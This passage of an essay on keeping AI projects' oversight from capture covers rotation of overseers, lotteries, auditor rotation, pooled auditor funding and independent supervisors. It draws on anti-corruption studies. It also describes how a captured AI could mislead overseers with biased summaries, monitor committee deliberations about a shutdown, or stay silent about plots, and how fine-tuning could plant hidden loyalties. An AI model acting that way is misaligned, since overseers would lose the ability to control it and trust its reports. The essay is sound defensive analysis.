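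But investigators need to know who approved what, which is why secure systems rely on signed approvals. An outside body could keep the names sealed except during an investigation. The captor then could not check whether a bribed member had voted as agreed, but an investigator could still trace the votes.

The same body could keep a record of dissent. In Schikora's game, the outcome did not show whether an official had objected before giving in. Members' provisional verdicts, written before a discussion, would preserve such objections if the project automatically sent copies to the outside body. If members kept changing their minds after talking to one colleague, the outside body would have a reason to ask why. But lawyers may advise members to write as little as possible, and the captor could use a leaked record to identify people to remove.

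Overseers and staff also need a protected channel for reporting wrongdoing to someone outside the captor's control without losing their jobs. Anonymity offers little protection when few people know about the wrongdoing. If three people know about a secret training step and one of them ordered it, an anonymous report leaves that person with only two suspects. Frequent random inspections would help protect whoever reported it, because an inspector could have made the discovery.

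### Advice from the AI under oversight

All these remedies need an overseer who can tell that something is wrong. As AI does more of a project's work, overseers will rely on AI to read logs, summarise test results and explain what a proposal would do. If they use the project's own AI, they are like a supervisor in Tirole's model who relies on the agent for information about the agent's own work. A captor who controls that AI doesn't need to bribe anyone, because a misleading summary can lead honest overseers to approve a bad proposal.

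Suppose a captor has biased the AI that advises a five-member committee, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. If each member independently follows the AI's advice 80% of the time and otherwise votes no, the captor's proposal has a 94% chance of passing. If two members get reliable advice elsewhere and always vote no, the chance falls to 51%. If three do, the proposal can't pass. The number of members with independent advice should therefore be at least the number needed to block a decision.

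Finding a second adviser is difficult. A rival company's model would work technically, but the project may not want to show a rival its plans. Overseers could run a downloaded model on their own machines, though it might be less capable than the one they are checking. They could also have a few human experts with direct access to the original records examine any case where the two AI advisers disagree. Whatever the arrangement, the project's leaders shouldn't choose the second adviser.

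AI can also reduce the number of people who might report a plot. Suppose a plot needs five people, each with an independent 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 17%, but this rises to 49% if obedient AI takes over the work of three of them. Training the AI to report improper requests would help, but copies of one model are likely to respond alike. If five copies either all report or all stay silent, and the chance that they report is 30%, the plot goes unreported 70% of the time, the same as if the captor had approached one person.

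A committee also needs to be able to deliberate without being observed by the AI it oversees. If that AI takes the minutes or can read the members' email, it could learn who is wavering over a shutdown and which argument might persuade them. A captor who controls the AI could learn the same things, then approach the weakest member or adjust the advice each member receives. In Schikora's experiment, one minute of chat was often enough to overcome a veto, even though neither official had studied the other's doubts beforehand. Members should hold their most important discussions away from the project's devices and software.

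Privacy also helps colluders, so the committee shouldn't be able to hide its discussions from everyone. A human secretary who doesn't work for the project could take the minutes on a separate computer and give a sealed copy to the body that holds the votes.

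## Rotating the people who oversee

Most corrupt deals need time, because an overseer and a training team must each learn what the other wants and whether the other keeps promises. Rotation shortens that time, but it also brings in people who know less about the job, and each change gives whoever picks the overseers another chance to pick badly.

### Terms, transfers and lots

A fixed term ends on a set date. If every committee member's term ends on the same date, the whole committee is replaced at once and nobody is left to explain its unfinished business. Staggered terms end at different times, so a five-seat committee might replace one member a year. A transfer keeps the overseers but moves them to other posts, for example from testing one model to testing another. Selection by lot chooses at random who serves, or who inspects what.

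Customs services rotate staff in several ways, because an officer at a quiet border crossing can easily strike a deal with a regular smuggler. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review from an anti-corruption centre in Norway, describes services that move officers between offices every few years, shuffle their shifts at random, or randomly choose which officer inspects each shipment. Choosing an officer at random for each inspection causes little disruption, since nobody has to move house or learn a new job.

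There is no standard interval for rotating staff. In 1998 the German government ordered its ministries to rotate staff in corruption-prone jobs every five years. Singapore allows civil servants up to ten years in a post, while Ukraine changed the staff of some mobile customs units every month. Italy's customs agency sets shorter postings for riskier jobs, which makes sense for an AI project too. Polish and Bulgarian border agencies exempted their high-ranking officials from rotation. An AI project should not copy that, because its senior overseers are the most useful to anyone trying to capture it.

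### How long a corrupt bargain lasts

Rotation works against bargains that depend on future favours. An overseer might keep quiet about a training team's rule-breaking in return for favours worth s every quarter. The overseer could instead take this quarter's favour and still report the team, which would bring a single gain of d, perhaps a reward or a promotion, but end the favours.

People usually value a favour next quarter a little less than one today. The discount factor δ measures this. At δ = 0.95, a favour worth 1 next quarter is worth 0.95 now. If there is a chance q that someone else takes over the post before then, the favour arrives only with probability 1 − q. Next quarter's favour is then worth s·x today, where x = δ(1 − q). The one after that is worth s·x², and so on, for a total of s·x/(1 − x). The overseer stays loyal to the team only if this total is at least d.

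The table takes s = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.95.

| Chance of replacement each quarter | Average time in post | Value of future favours | Does the bargain last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 19.0 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 5 years | 9.3 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 2.5 years | 5.9 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 1.7 years | 4.2 | No |
| 0.25 | 1 year | 2.5 | No |

The bargain breaks down once q exceeds about 0.12, or an average of roughly two years in post. On these numbers, Germany's five-year postings would be too long to prevent it.

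In theory, a known leaving date should work even better than a random one. In the last quarter the overseer has no future favours to lose, and so reports the team. The team foresees this and offers no favours that quarter, which leaves the overseer with nothing to lose by reporting the team in the quarter before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, so the bargain never starts. But few people reason that far ahead. In the bribery experiments described below, many players bribed even though they knew the game would end after 30 rounds.

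The calculation does not apply to a single bribe large enough that no further dealings are needed. It also assumes that the bargain ends when the overseer leaves, but a successor might continue it. If the team faces the same numbers and a new overseer arrives with probability 0.2 each quarter, the team should find the bargain not worth keeping. But if half the new overseers continue the bargain, the team's probability of losing it each quarter is only 0.1, and the bargain lasts.

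### More people, more chances

Each replacement also risks appointing someone corrupt. If each of five members has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance of a corrupt majority is 0.86%, as in the earlier table of approval rules. If ten entirely new committees serve in turn, the chance that at least one has a corrupt majority is 1 − 0.99144¹⁰, or 8.2%.

How much rotation helps depends on whether a later committee can undo a corrupt one's damage. Over twenty years, a permanent committee has a 0.86% chance of being corrupt the whole time. Ten two-year committees are much more likely to include a corrupt one, but it will usually last only two years. The expected time under a corrupt majority is about two months in both cases. If the damage is a lax reporting rule, short spells are better because the next committee can tighten the rule again. But a corrupt committee can approve publishing a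 model's weights in one afternoon, and no later committee can take them back.

Some harms don't require a corrupt majority. For example, one corrupt member could leak everything the committee has seen. The chance of at least one corrupt member is 41% on a committee of five, and 99.5% among the fifty people who would serve on ten such committees.

These figures are based on the assumption that long-serving members are no more corruptible than new ones, which would make rotation pointless. If long service raised each member's chance of being corrupt from 10% to more than about 23%, the permanent committee would be more dangerous than the rotating one, even for irreversible decisions. Nobody has measured this effect in the overseers of an AI project, so the best available evidence comes from other settings.

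### Bribing a stranger

The German directive prompted a laboratory experiment, reported in *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) and published in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. Participants in Bonn, mostly students, played a "firm" or an "official" for 30 rounds. The neutrally worded instructions never mentioned bribery. In the rotation version, 54 people got a new random partner every round. They were compared with 36 people from an earlier experiment who kept the same partner throughout.

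In each round, the firm could pay a small fee to offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, an invented currency. If the official accepted, the experimenters tripled the money, but there was a 0.3% chance that both players would be thrown out and lose everything they had earned. The official then chose between an honest option, which paid the firm and the official 36 talers each, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30. The corrupt option also took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the room.

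An official who accepted a bribe of 6 talers and returned the favour ended the round with 48, as did the firm. One who accepted the same bribe and then chose honestly got 54, so betraying the firm paid 6 talers more in that round. This cost the official nothing later if partners changed every round, but with a fixed partner it could cost 12 talers in every later round, because honest play would bring 36 instead of 48.

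| | Fixed partners | New partner every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds with a corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Rotation did not make officials more likely to turn down a bribe, but it made them less likely to do what the firm had paid for, and firms offered less. One round in seven still ended corruptly, even between anonymous strangers who would not deal with each other again, apparently because a few people feel some obligation to honour a corrupt deal.

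Abbink's experiment tested an idealised form of rotation. Real officials have names and reputations, so a firm can ask around about a new official. The experiment also left out the cost of training replacements.

Later experiments agree more about how rotation affects officials than about how it affects bribers. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries were less likely to return a stranger's favour. German firms seem to have expected this, since they bribed strangers less often and offered them less, but Chinese firms did not significantly change their behaviour. According to U4, Bühren attributes this to *guanxi*, the strong ties of trust and reciprocity in Chinese business, which might lead a briber to expect cooperation even from a stranger. This is only one possible explanation for the difference between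 the two groups of participants.

Fišar, Krčál and colleagues, in *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation didn't reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer bad decisions as a result. *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* (2014), an earlier Czech experiment, contradicts Abbink. It found more bribery with rotation than without it, and the number of rounds between rotations made no difference.

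Rotation probably makes an overseer a less reliable accomplice, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and rotation may not stop people from trying to collude.

### When the customs officers moved

Field evidence is thin, partly because successful bribes leave few records. Moldova's customs service rotated 168 people in the second half of 2002. According to U4, the service reported that after it replaced 80% of the staff at its office in Cahul, the office collected more in one week than in the whole previous month. The service was reporting on itself, though, and covered only one week, when smugglers may have been waiting to see what the new officers were like. In a Kenyan survey of 107 people working in customs, 70% agreed that rotation had raised revenue, but this is only their opinion.

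Rotation did little in Serbia in the 1990s because corrupt networks were large enough to adapt to new border crossings. Several rounds of rotation in a Shenzhen customs division failed to stop bribery, which other divisions also practised. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the successors continued the corrupt bargain.

Fixed middlemen can keep corruption going even when officials rotate. U4 describes a model by the economist Bayar in which rotation makes it too expensive for each client to befriend every new official, so a broker does it for all of them and charges a commission. Because the broker spreads the cost over many clients, corruption can become cheaper and more common than it was before rotation. Bayar's remedy is to rotate officials faster than the broker can befriend them. An AI project would also have fixed middlemen, such as the company lawyers and liaison staff who brief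 each new overseer, and rotating them too would be simpler than rotating the overseers faster.

Rotation protects less if someone leaks the schedule. In Mexico, a customs secretary sold a secret rota to organised criminals, who then knew which officers would be working where. An AI project could defend against this by choosing inspectors by lot shortly before each inspection, so that there is no rota to sell.

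### New auditors and old clients

Auditors face a problem similar to that of the overseers of an AI project, because they spend years inside the companies whose accounts they check. Regulators can rotate the individual partner who leads the audit or the whole audit firm.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the rules that followed it require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to leave after five years and stay away for five more, but the audit firm can remain indefinitely. The European Union requires firms to rotate as well as partners. AXA XL's *New EU Audit Directive*, an insurer's guide, gives a basic limit of ten years for firms, which a company can extend by ten years if it holds a public tender, or by fourteen if it adds a second firm for a joint audit. The firm must then stay away for four years.

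Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975, so it has much more experience of mandatory rotation. In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015) found that new firms worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year and charged 16% less, but more than made up for the discount later. Outgoing firms didn't reduce their effort, though they charged 7% more in their final year. Despite the new firms' extra hours, audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later years. Cameran and colleagues conclude that the Italian evidence does not support mandatory rotation.

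Incentives may matter as well as inexperience. Italian audit firms could serve up to three consecutive three-year terms. In a study reported in Zanella's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found that auditors were more cautious in the third term than in the first two. They suggest that a firm has a reason to please its client while it hopes for another term, but not in its last. A firm in its third term also knows its client better, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Both favour a single long, non-renewable term, which gives an overseer time to learn and no reason to please anyone for the sake of reappointment.

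Evidence from China is more favourable to rotation, but it concerns the rotation of individual audit partners. Since October 2003, partners there have had to leave a client after five years, or sooner if the company has just gone public. CUHK Business School's *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* summarises a study of 6,341 annual audits between 2006 and 2010, which measured how often auditors made a company correct its earnings before publication. Lead partners were more likely to require a correction in their last year before a mandatory change, and their successors were more likely to do so in their first year.

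The departing partner seems to have been tidying up before a colleague looked through the files. This benefit of rotation is separate from breaking up a friendship, and an AI project could get it with little effort by having each new overseer re-examine a sample of the previous one's decisions. Keeping the same firm presumably helped too, since the new partner could draw on its files and staff.

China lets audit partners who have been rotated off a client return after two years. According to *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?*, a former partner was more likely to return to clients whose auditors had required larger corrections shortly before the two years ended. Returning partners also treated their old clients more favourably. It looks as if some companies disliked the stricter replacement and waited for the former partner to return, so a partner and client can resume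 their old arrangement after a short gap.

### Inspectors who live next door

Some American inspectors work full time at the places they inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and lets them stay for up to seven years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, normally moves the lead examiner of a large bank after about five years.

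Regulators accept such long tours because a resident inspector needs time to learn one plant's pumps, valves and routines well enough to notice when something is off. By the earlier calculation, seven years is far too long to break up a corrupt bargain, so the tour limit can't be the main protection. The inspectors are salaried employees of the regulator, and colleagues and managers elsewhere review their work. If an AI project copied the seven-year tours without this outside employment and review, the tours alone would give it little protection against capture.

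### How Venice chose its doge

Drawing lots can also protect the choice of overseer. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, Venice chose its doge, or head of state, through alternating rounds of lots and votes. The process began with the members of the Great Council who were over thirty.

| Step | Method | Men remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot among the council members | 30 |
| 2 | Lot among the 30 | 9 |
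| 3 | The 9 elect | 40 |
| 4 | Lot among the 40 | 12 |
| 5 | The 12 elect | 25 |
| 6 | Lot among the 25 | 9 |
| 7 | The 9 elect | 45 |
| 8 | Lot among the 45 | 11 |
| 9 | The 11 elect | 41 |
| 10 | The 41 elect the doge, with at least 25 votes | 1 |

Drawing lots made bribery a poor investment. Someone who bribed all of the first nine men could fill the forty with friends, but the next lot would remove 28 of them. Nobody knew in advance who would be among the final 41.

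The voting rule usually let a large minority force a compromise but seldom let it dictate the result. Each of the forty needed the support of seven of the nine electors. A faction with 40% of the council had only a 2.5% chance of getting at least seven of the nine places, which would let it choose all forty itself. But it had a 77% chance of getting at least three, enough to block any candidate it opposed.

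Venice rotated its more dangerous offices quickly. Members of the Council of Ten, which handled state security, served one-year terms and could not serve two in a row. Its three heads changed every month and had to keep away from society during that month, so that nobody could approach them with a bribe.

All of this protected Venice's nobles from one another but gave nobody else a say, because only nobles could sit on the Great Council. How well a random draw prevents capture depends on who is in the pool. Suppose an AI project draws five overseers from a pool of twenty qualified people. A captor with two friends in the pool can't get a majority, but one who gets eight friends into it has a 30% chance of getting one. Several bodies that the project's leaders don't control should therefore nominate candidates, and outsiders should be able to watch the draw.

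### Expertise and the permanent staff

Frequent rotation means that more overseers are new to the job, and newcomers make mistakes. If the job takes a year to learn and members of a five-seat committee serve staggered two-year terms, two or three of them will always be learning. With five-year terms, only one will be. Even simple handovers can go wrong. U4 mentions that poor planning for rotation in El Salvador's customs service left some staff without the access they needed, which caused widespread delays.

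A committee of newcomers will rely on whoever has been there longest. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that many company directors work part-time and depend on information from management. Rotation makes this dependence worse. A secretary who has served six committees knows which files matter and which questions past members regretted not asking, and anyone who controls that secretary hardly needs to control the members. The same risk arises if the project's own AI writes the briefings, because it stays when members leave. The committee should hire its own staff and rotate them too, though not in the same year as the members they advise.

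### Who decides where people go

Whoever controls the rota can abuse it. U4 cites a warning that corrupt superiors could punish honest subordinates by transferring them. In a study of the Turkish national police, most respondents thought superiors often applied the rotation policy unfairly. One admitted getting a fake health report from a doctor to avoid a move he considered a politically motivated demotion. In Benin, customs officers paid bribes to get lucrative posts and then took more bribes to recover the money.

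An AI company's chief executive could likewise move a persistent tester to a harmless project and call it routine rotation. The company should therefore publish rotation dates in advance and assign people by lot, so that an early transfer needs an explanation.

Staggered terms also slow an appointing authority that has been captured. If all five terms end together, a captor can replace the whole committee in a day. If one seat falls vacant each year, filling three seats takes between two and three years, and filling four takes a year more. But this protection fails if members leave early. Schuett and colleagues recall that nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Principled resignations like these would let a captor fill nine seats at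 once.

### Jobs after office

An overseer who expects to work for the project later may already act in its interest. The project can also use job offers to replace the favours that rotation cuts off, because it can reward overseers after they leave. De Chiara and Schwarz's model, in which a firm hires lenient officials to encourage others to be lenient, still works under rotation. Short terms may even help the firm, since more officials will be looking for their next job.

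The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which a former overseer may not work for the body they oversaw. Under a 2004 US law, some senior bank examiners may not take pay from a bank for one year after they leave the regulator if they held that role at the bank for at least two months of their final year.

A one-year wait is probably too short to deter much. At the earlier discount factor of 0.95 a quarter, it takes only 19% off the value of a promised job. If the job is worth 10 to the overseer and reporting the project is worth 5, reporting becomes the better choice only when the wait reaches three and a half years. A real promise is worth somewhat less, because the company may break it or the boss who made it may leave. But a job at a leading AI company could easily be worth more than twice any reward for honesty.

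A long ban also discourages good people from serving. Much of the relevant expertise is at a few companies, so someone barred from all of them for four years might have to leave the field. A fairer rule would bar former overseers only from working for the project they oversaw and its major investors, and would pay them part of their salary during the ban.

Cooling-off rules should cover government posts as well as private jobs. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how President Trump appointed Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, to a new task force that manages the US government's relationship with leading AI companies. Ferguson's agency was investigating several of those companies at the time. This isn't evidence of misconduct, but someone who must both investigate a company and maintain good relations with it has conflicting duties, and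 a ban on private jobs would not prevent that conflict.

### A schedule for an AI oversight committee

By these calculations, breaking up corrupt bargains requires rotating overseers about every two years, but longer terms are better for expertise and for irreversible decisions. A committee can get most of the benefits of both by keeping its members for five years and changing each member's inspection assignment every year.

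The schedule below rests on these assumptions:

- The committee has five seats. Three votes decide ordinary matters, and irreversible ones take four.
- A new member needs about a year to learn the job.
- A corrupt bargain between a member and a team has the values used earlier: s = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.95 a quarter. It does not pass to the next member.
- Each appointee is corruptible with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

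Each member may serve only one five-year term. To stagger the terms, the first five members draw lots for terms of one to five years. Each member leads the inspection of one of the five decisions that someone trying to capture the project would want to control: training runs, the model specification, access to the weights, internal use of models, and the appointment of overseers. The lead member reads the original records and meets the staff, but all five members vote on everything.

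Every January the members draw lots for these roles. Nobody may take a role that they held in either of the previous two years. Here is one possible set of draws:

| Year | Seat A | Seat B | Seat C | Seat D | Seat E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | Specification | Weights | Internal use | Overseers |
| 2 | Weights (new member) | Overseers | Training | Specification | Internal use |
| 3 | Internal use | Weights (new member) | Specification | Overseers | Training |
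| 4 | Specification | Training | Overseers (new member) | Internal use | Weights |
| 5 | Training | Internal use | Weights | Overseers (new member) | Specification |

When a member makes a deal with a team in the first quarter of the year, at most three more quarters of favours remain. Those favours are worth 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 = 2.7, well below the 5 the member would gain by reporting.

The member in seat D returns to internal use in year 4, so the team there might try to resume an old bargain. Even if the member had been certain of returning, the later favours would have added only about 2.0 at the start of year 1, bringing the total to 4.7. A gap of one year instead of two would have raised the total above 5.

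Over twenty years, 24 people would serve on the committee. The chance that three corrupt members sit on it together at some point is about 8.4%, roughly the same as with ten entirely new committees. That is too high for irreversible decisions, so these require four votes, and the chance of four corrupt members sitting together is under 1%.

Each new member would spend their first three months rechecking a sample of their predecessor's decisions. Two reserve members, already vetted and drawn by lot, would fill sudden vacancies. Irreversible decisions would still require four votes, however many seats were empty. For four years after leaving, members could not work for the project or its major investors, and would receive part of their salary.

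The first year is the weakest, because all five members are learning at once. The project could start the committee a few months before any large training run, or borrow experienced inspectors from another industry. The yearly draw also does not prevent a deal that includes a majority of the members, since they would still vote together whatever roles they held. Whether a yearly draw is frequent enough depends on the size of the favours. If they were worth 2 a quarter instead of 1, the remaining three quarters would be worth 5.4, and members would have to change roles more than once a year.

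## Using several independent organisations

The same project may appoint, pay and brief every member of an oversight committee, however often they change roles. Another person from the same organisation adds one more judgement, while a second organisation can also bring a separate employer, budget, legal duty and source of information.

A chief executive cannot fire or cut the budget of a tester who works for somebody else. An inspector with a statutory duty to report a failed test would break the law by keeping quiet, while an employee who did so might only be following instructions. An organisation with its own tools may also notice different problems. NASA says that software problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station were discovered well after both had entered service, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on them. It credits new tools and perspectives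 with finding such problems.

### NASA's three kinds of independence

NASA has a separate programme for checking software whose failure could kill astronauts. NASA's *IV&V Overview* divides the work into verification, which checks whether the developers are building the product right, and validation, which checks whether they are building the right product. An AI project needs both. If a captor rewrote the specification, a model that followed it perfectly would still pass verification, and only validation could catch the change.

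NASA requires independence of three kinds:

- **Technical:** the checkers use their own expertise to assess the developers' methods and products.
- **Managerial:** a separate organisation runs the checks. It decides which parts to examine, how and when to examine them, and which problems to pursue.
- **Financial:** an organisation independent of the developers holds the budget.

An AI evaluator can easily have one of these kinds of independence without the others. Suppose an outside laboratory has excellent researchers, but the AI company chooses which version of the model they see, limits them to a week and pays for the work. The laboratory has only technical independence. The company could show it a clean version of the model, or hire a more agreeable evaluator next time.

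NASA's own programme is not completely independent financially. Its core budget comes from outside the projects it checks, but projects may also pay it directly for extra services and can stop buying them. A National Academies report warned that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to reduce independent checking just when they should increase it.

The checkers and the developers also both work for NASA. This does little harm when the aim is to find software errors, since the head of the agency wants to find them too. But it would be a serious weakness if the checkers had to guard against the head of the agency.

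### A supervisor who can stop the project

An organisation can be independent in all three ways and still have no power. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a supervisory team inside each leading AI company, with the same access as an employee, independent funding and the authority to halt certain actions. They contrast this team with the outside evaluators AI companies have begun to let in, who can look, warn and publish but cannot stop anything.

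Their model is bank supervision. A bank supervisor starts with a question, moves on to a warning and then an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. Banks take the early steps seriously because they know what may follow. In an AI company, the team would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body outside the company, with a time limit for each step. Someone who does not report to the chief executive could stop three things:

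1. Starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power.
2. Releasing a model above a stated level of capability.
3. Letting autonomous AI agents operate outside a sandbox, a closed test environment.

This list is better suited to preventing accidents than capture. It would not stop an executive from copying the weights, rewriting the model specification or using a powerful unreleased model for private ends. Someone trying to capture the project could also add a hidden loyalty by fine-tuning, which takes far less computing power than the original training and so would probably fall below the threshold. A supervisor meant to prevent capture should be able to stop these actions too.

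The companies would pay into a common fund administered by the independent body, so that none of them paid its own supervisors. The body would have five to seven members, none of them from a company it judges, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the body's money, so it would need at least five contributors. If there were exactly five and one left, the other four would each be providing 25%, which is over the limit. Rosenbacke and colleagues should therefore recruit many more than five. They do propose charging large investors as well as AI companies, and having two years' funding in place before the body publishes its first judgement.

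The proposal gives the independent body conflicting roles, though. In one part, the body only reads companies' written answers about who controls what, and does not inspect weights or certify safety. Elsewhere, it is the last step in the supervisor's escalation process, and only it can extend an emergency stop. To do that well, it would need its own technical staff and access. It is also risky for a short emergency stop to expire by default, because a captor could wait it out while the body was divided or short of members. For irreversible actions, the stop should last until the body votes to lift it.

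All this could start with a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the New York clearing house, an association of banks that policed its own members in the days before the country had a central bank. When a bank was the subject of rumours, the clearing house inspected it and made the results public, and a bank that did badly could lose its membership, at least for a time. But an AI company facing a stop on years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers insist on supervision as a condition of doing business, and they accept that lasting oversight will need a law. (Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies doing more of it.)

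### Paying auditors from a common pool

The closest thing to a test of pooled funding comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise. Yet auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were presumably making the readings up.

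Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Roughly half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
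2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. A separate technical agency rechecked a random sample of readings, with a 20% chance of a visit. It arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the rechecks showed them to be.

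The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the agencies also rechecked a random sample of these plants so the researchers could compare the two systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, to around 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the result. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the reduction.

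All four changes came together, so the trial does not show how much pooled payment achieved by itself. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The rechecks probably mattered a lot too. If each false report independently had a 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who filed ten would have only an 11% chance of avoiding a recheck on all of them. The three-year limit on working for one plant had been in force all along, so rotation had not been enough to keep the audits honest.

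Rechecking would be harder in an AI project. A second agency can measure the same waste water again, but no instrument detects hidden loyalties, and two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model has one. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes what is being inspected and checks whether the inspector reports the change. The common fund could likewise include some models with a deliberately planted loyalty among those it gives evaluators, and pay the evaluators according to how many of the planted loyalties they found.

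### Two regulators taking turns

Independent organisations may apply the same rules differently. Many American banks have both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law meant to reduce red tape let the two take turns examining each bank, so that it would have one examination every 12 or 18 months instead of two.

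*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used these turns as a natural experiment covering 1996 to 2010. Comparing regulators is normally misleading because banks can choose the one they prefer. Here the turns followed the calendar, so federal examiners were not sent in response to trouble at a bank. Each examination ended with a rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. The banks in the sample were fairly healthy, since only those rated 1 or 2 could join the scheme.

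Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 69% of those to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. On average, ratings worsened after federal examinations and improved after state ones. The gap was widest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

Banks also held more capital, recorded more bad loans and made lower profits under federal supervision. Some of these changes began before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for the stricter regulator.

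Bribery and the hope of future jobs did not explain the difference. State regulators were more lenient when local unemployment was high, and when they had less money and fewer skilled staff. States with more lenient regulators also had more bank failures, though this is only a correlation. Agarwal and colleagues also compared supervision before and after the 1994 law, and found that it was more lenient when the two regulators took turns than when both examined a bank every time.

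An AI project whose overseers took turns could save its most questionable proposals for the lenient one. It would be safer to have both examine the same decision and keep any serious finding open until the organisation that raised it is satisfied. The results also suggest that a regional government would be an unreliable overseer if its economy depended on an AI company's data centres, because it would have the same reason to be lenient as a state regulator facing high unemployment.

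### When extra checkers make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

One risk of adding organisations is that any one of them can bring down the whole system. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, relates Sagan's example of an aircraft with several engines. More engines make a total loss of power less likely but a fire more likely, and a fire in any one of them can destroy the aircraft. At a nuclear site, the equivalent of a fire is a guard who works for the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

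Reviewers also rely on one another. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because some switches were upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, since each could assume that somebody else had checked the switches.

Finally, operators may take more risks because they feel protected. An AI company that expects three outside organisations to test its model might train a more dangerous one than it otherwise would.

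Nobody has the numbers needed to tell how much shirking matters. In Sagan's illustration, one guard stops 75% of attacks, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tried milder assumptions, in which each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness to 85% or 95% of what it was. If n guards each succeed with probability e, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

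| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.85 | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in every column of the table, but the effect of a sixth ranges from harmless to disastrous. Bunn doubts the disastrous case because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think that adding guards reduces effectiveness to zero. A larger force can also use two-person rules that a small one can't staff. Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found that traitors could make extra guards counterproductive and that shirking made this worse. Overconfidence alone didn't make extra guards counterproductive, but it left the system more exposed to traitors.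 The simulation uses assumed numbers, so it can't settle the argument.

Bunn suggests measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers. An AI project could do this fairly cheaply by giving several evaluators a model with a planted flaw and telling only some of them that others are checking it too. If those who know about the others find the flaw less often, they are shirking. The project could then make each organisation solely responsible for certain tests.

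### Boeing's checkers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

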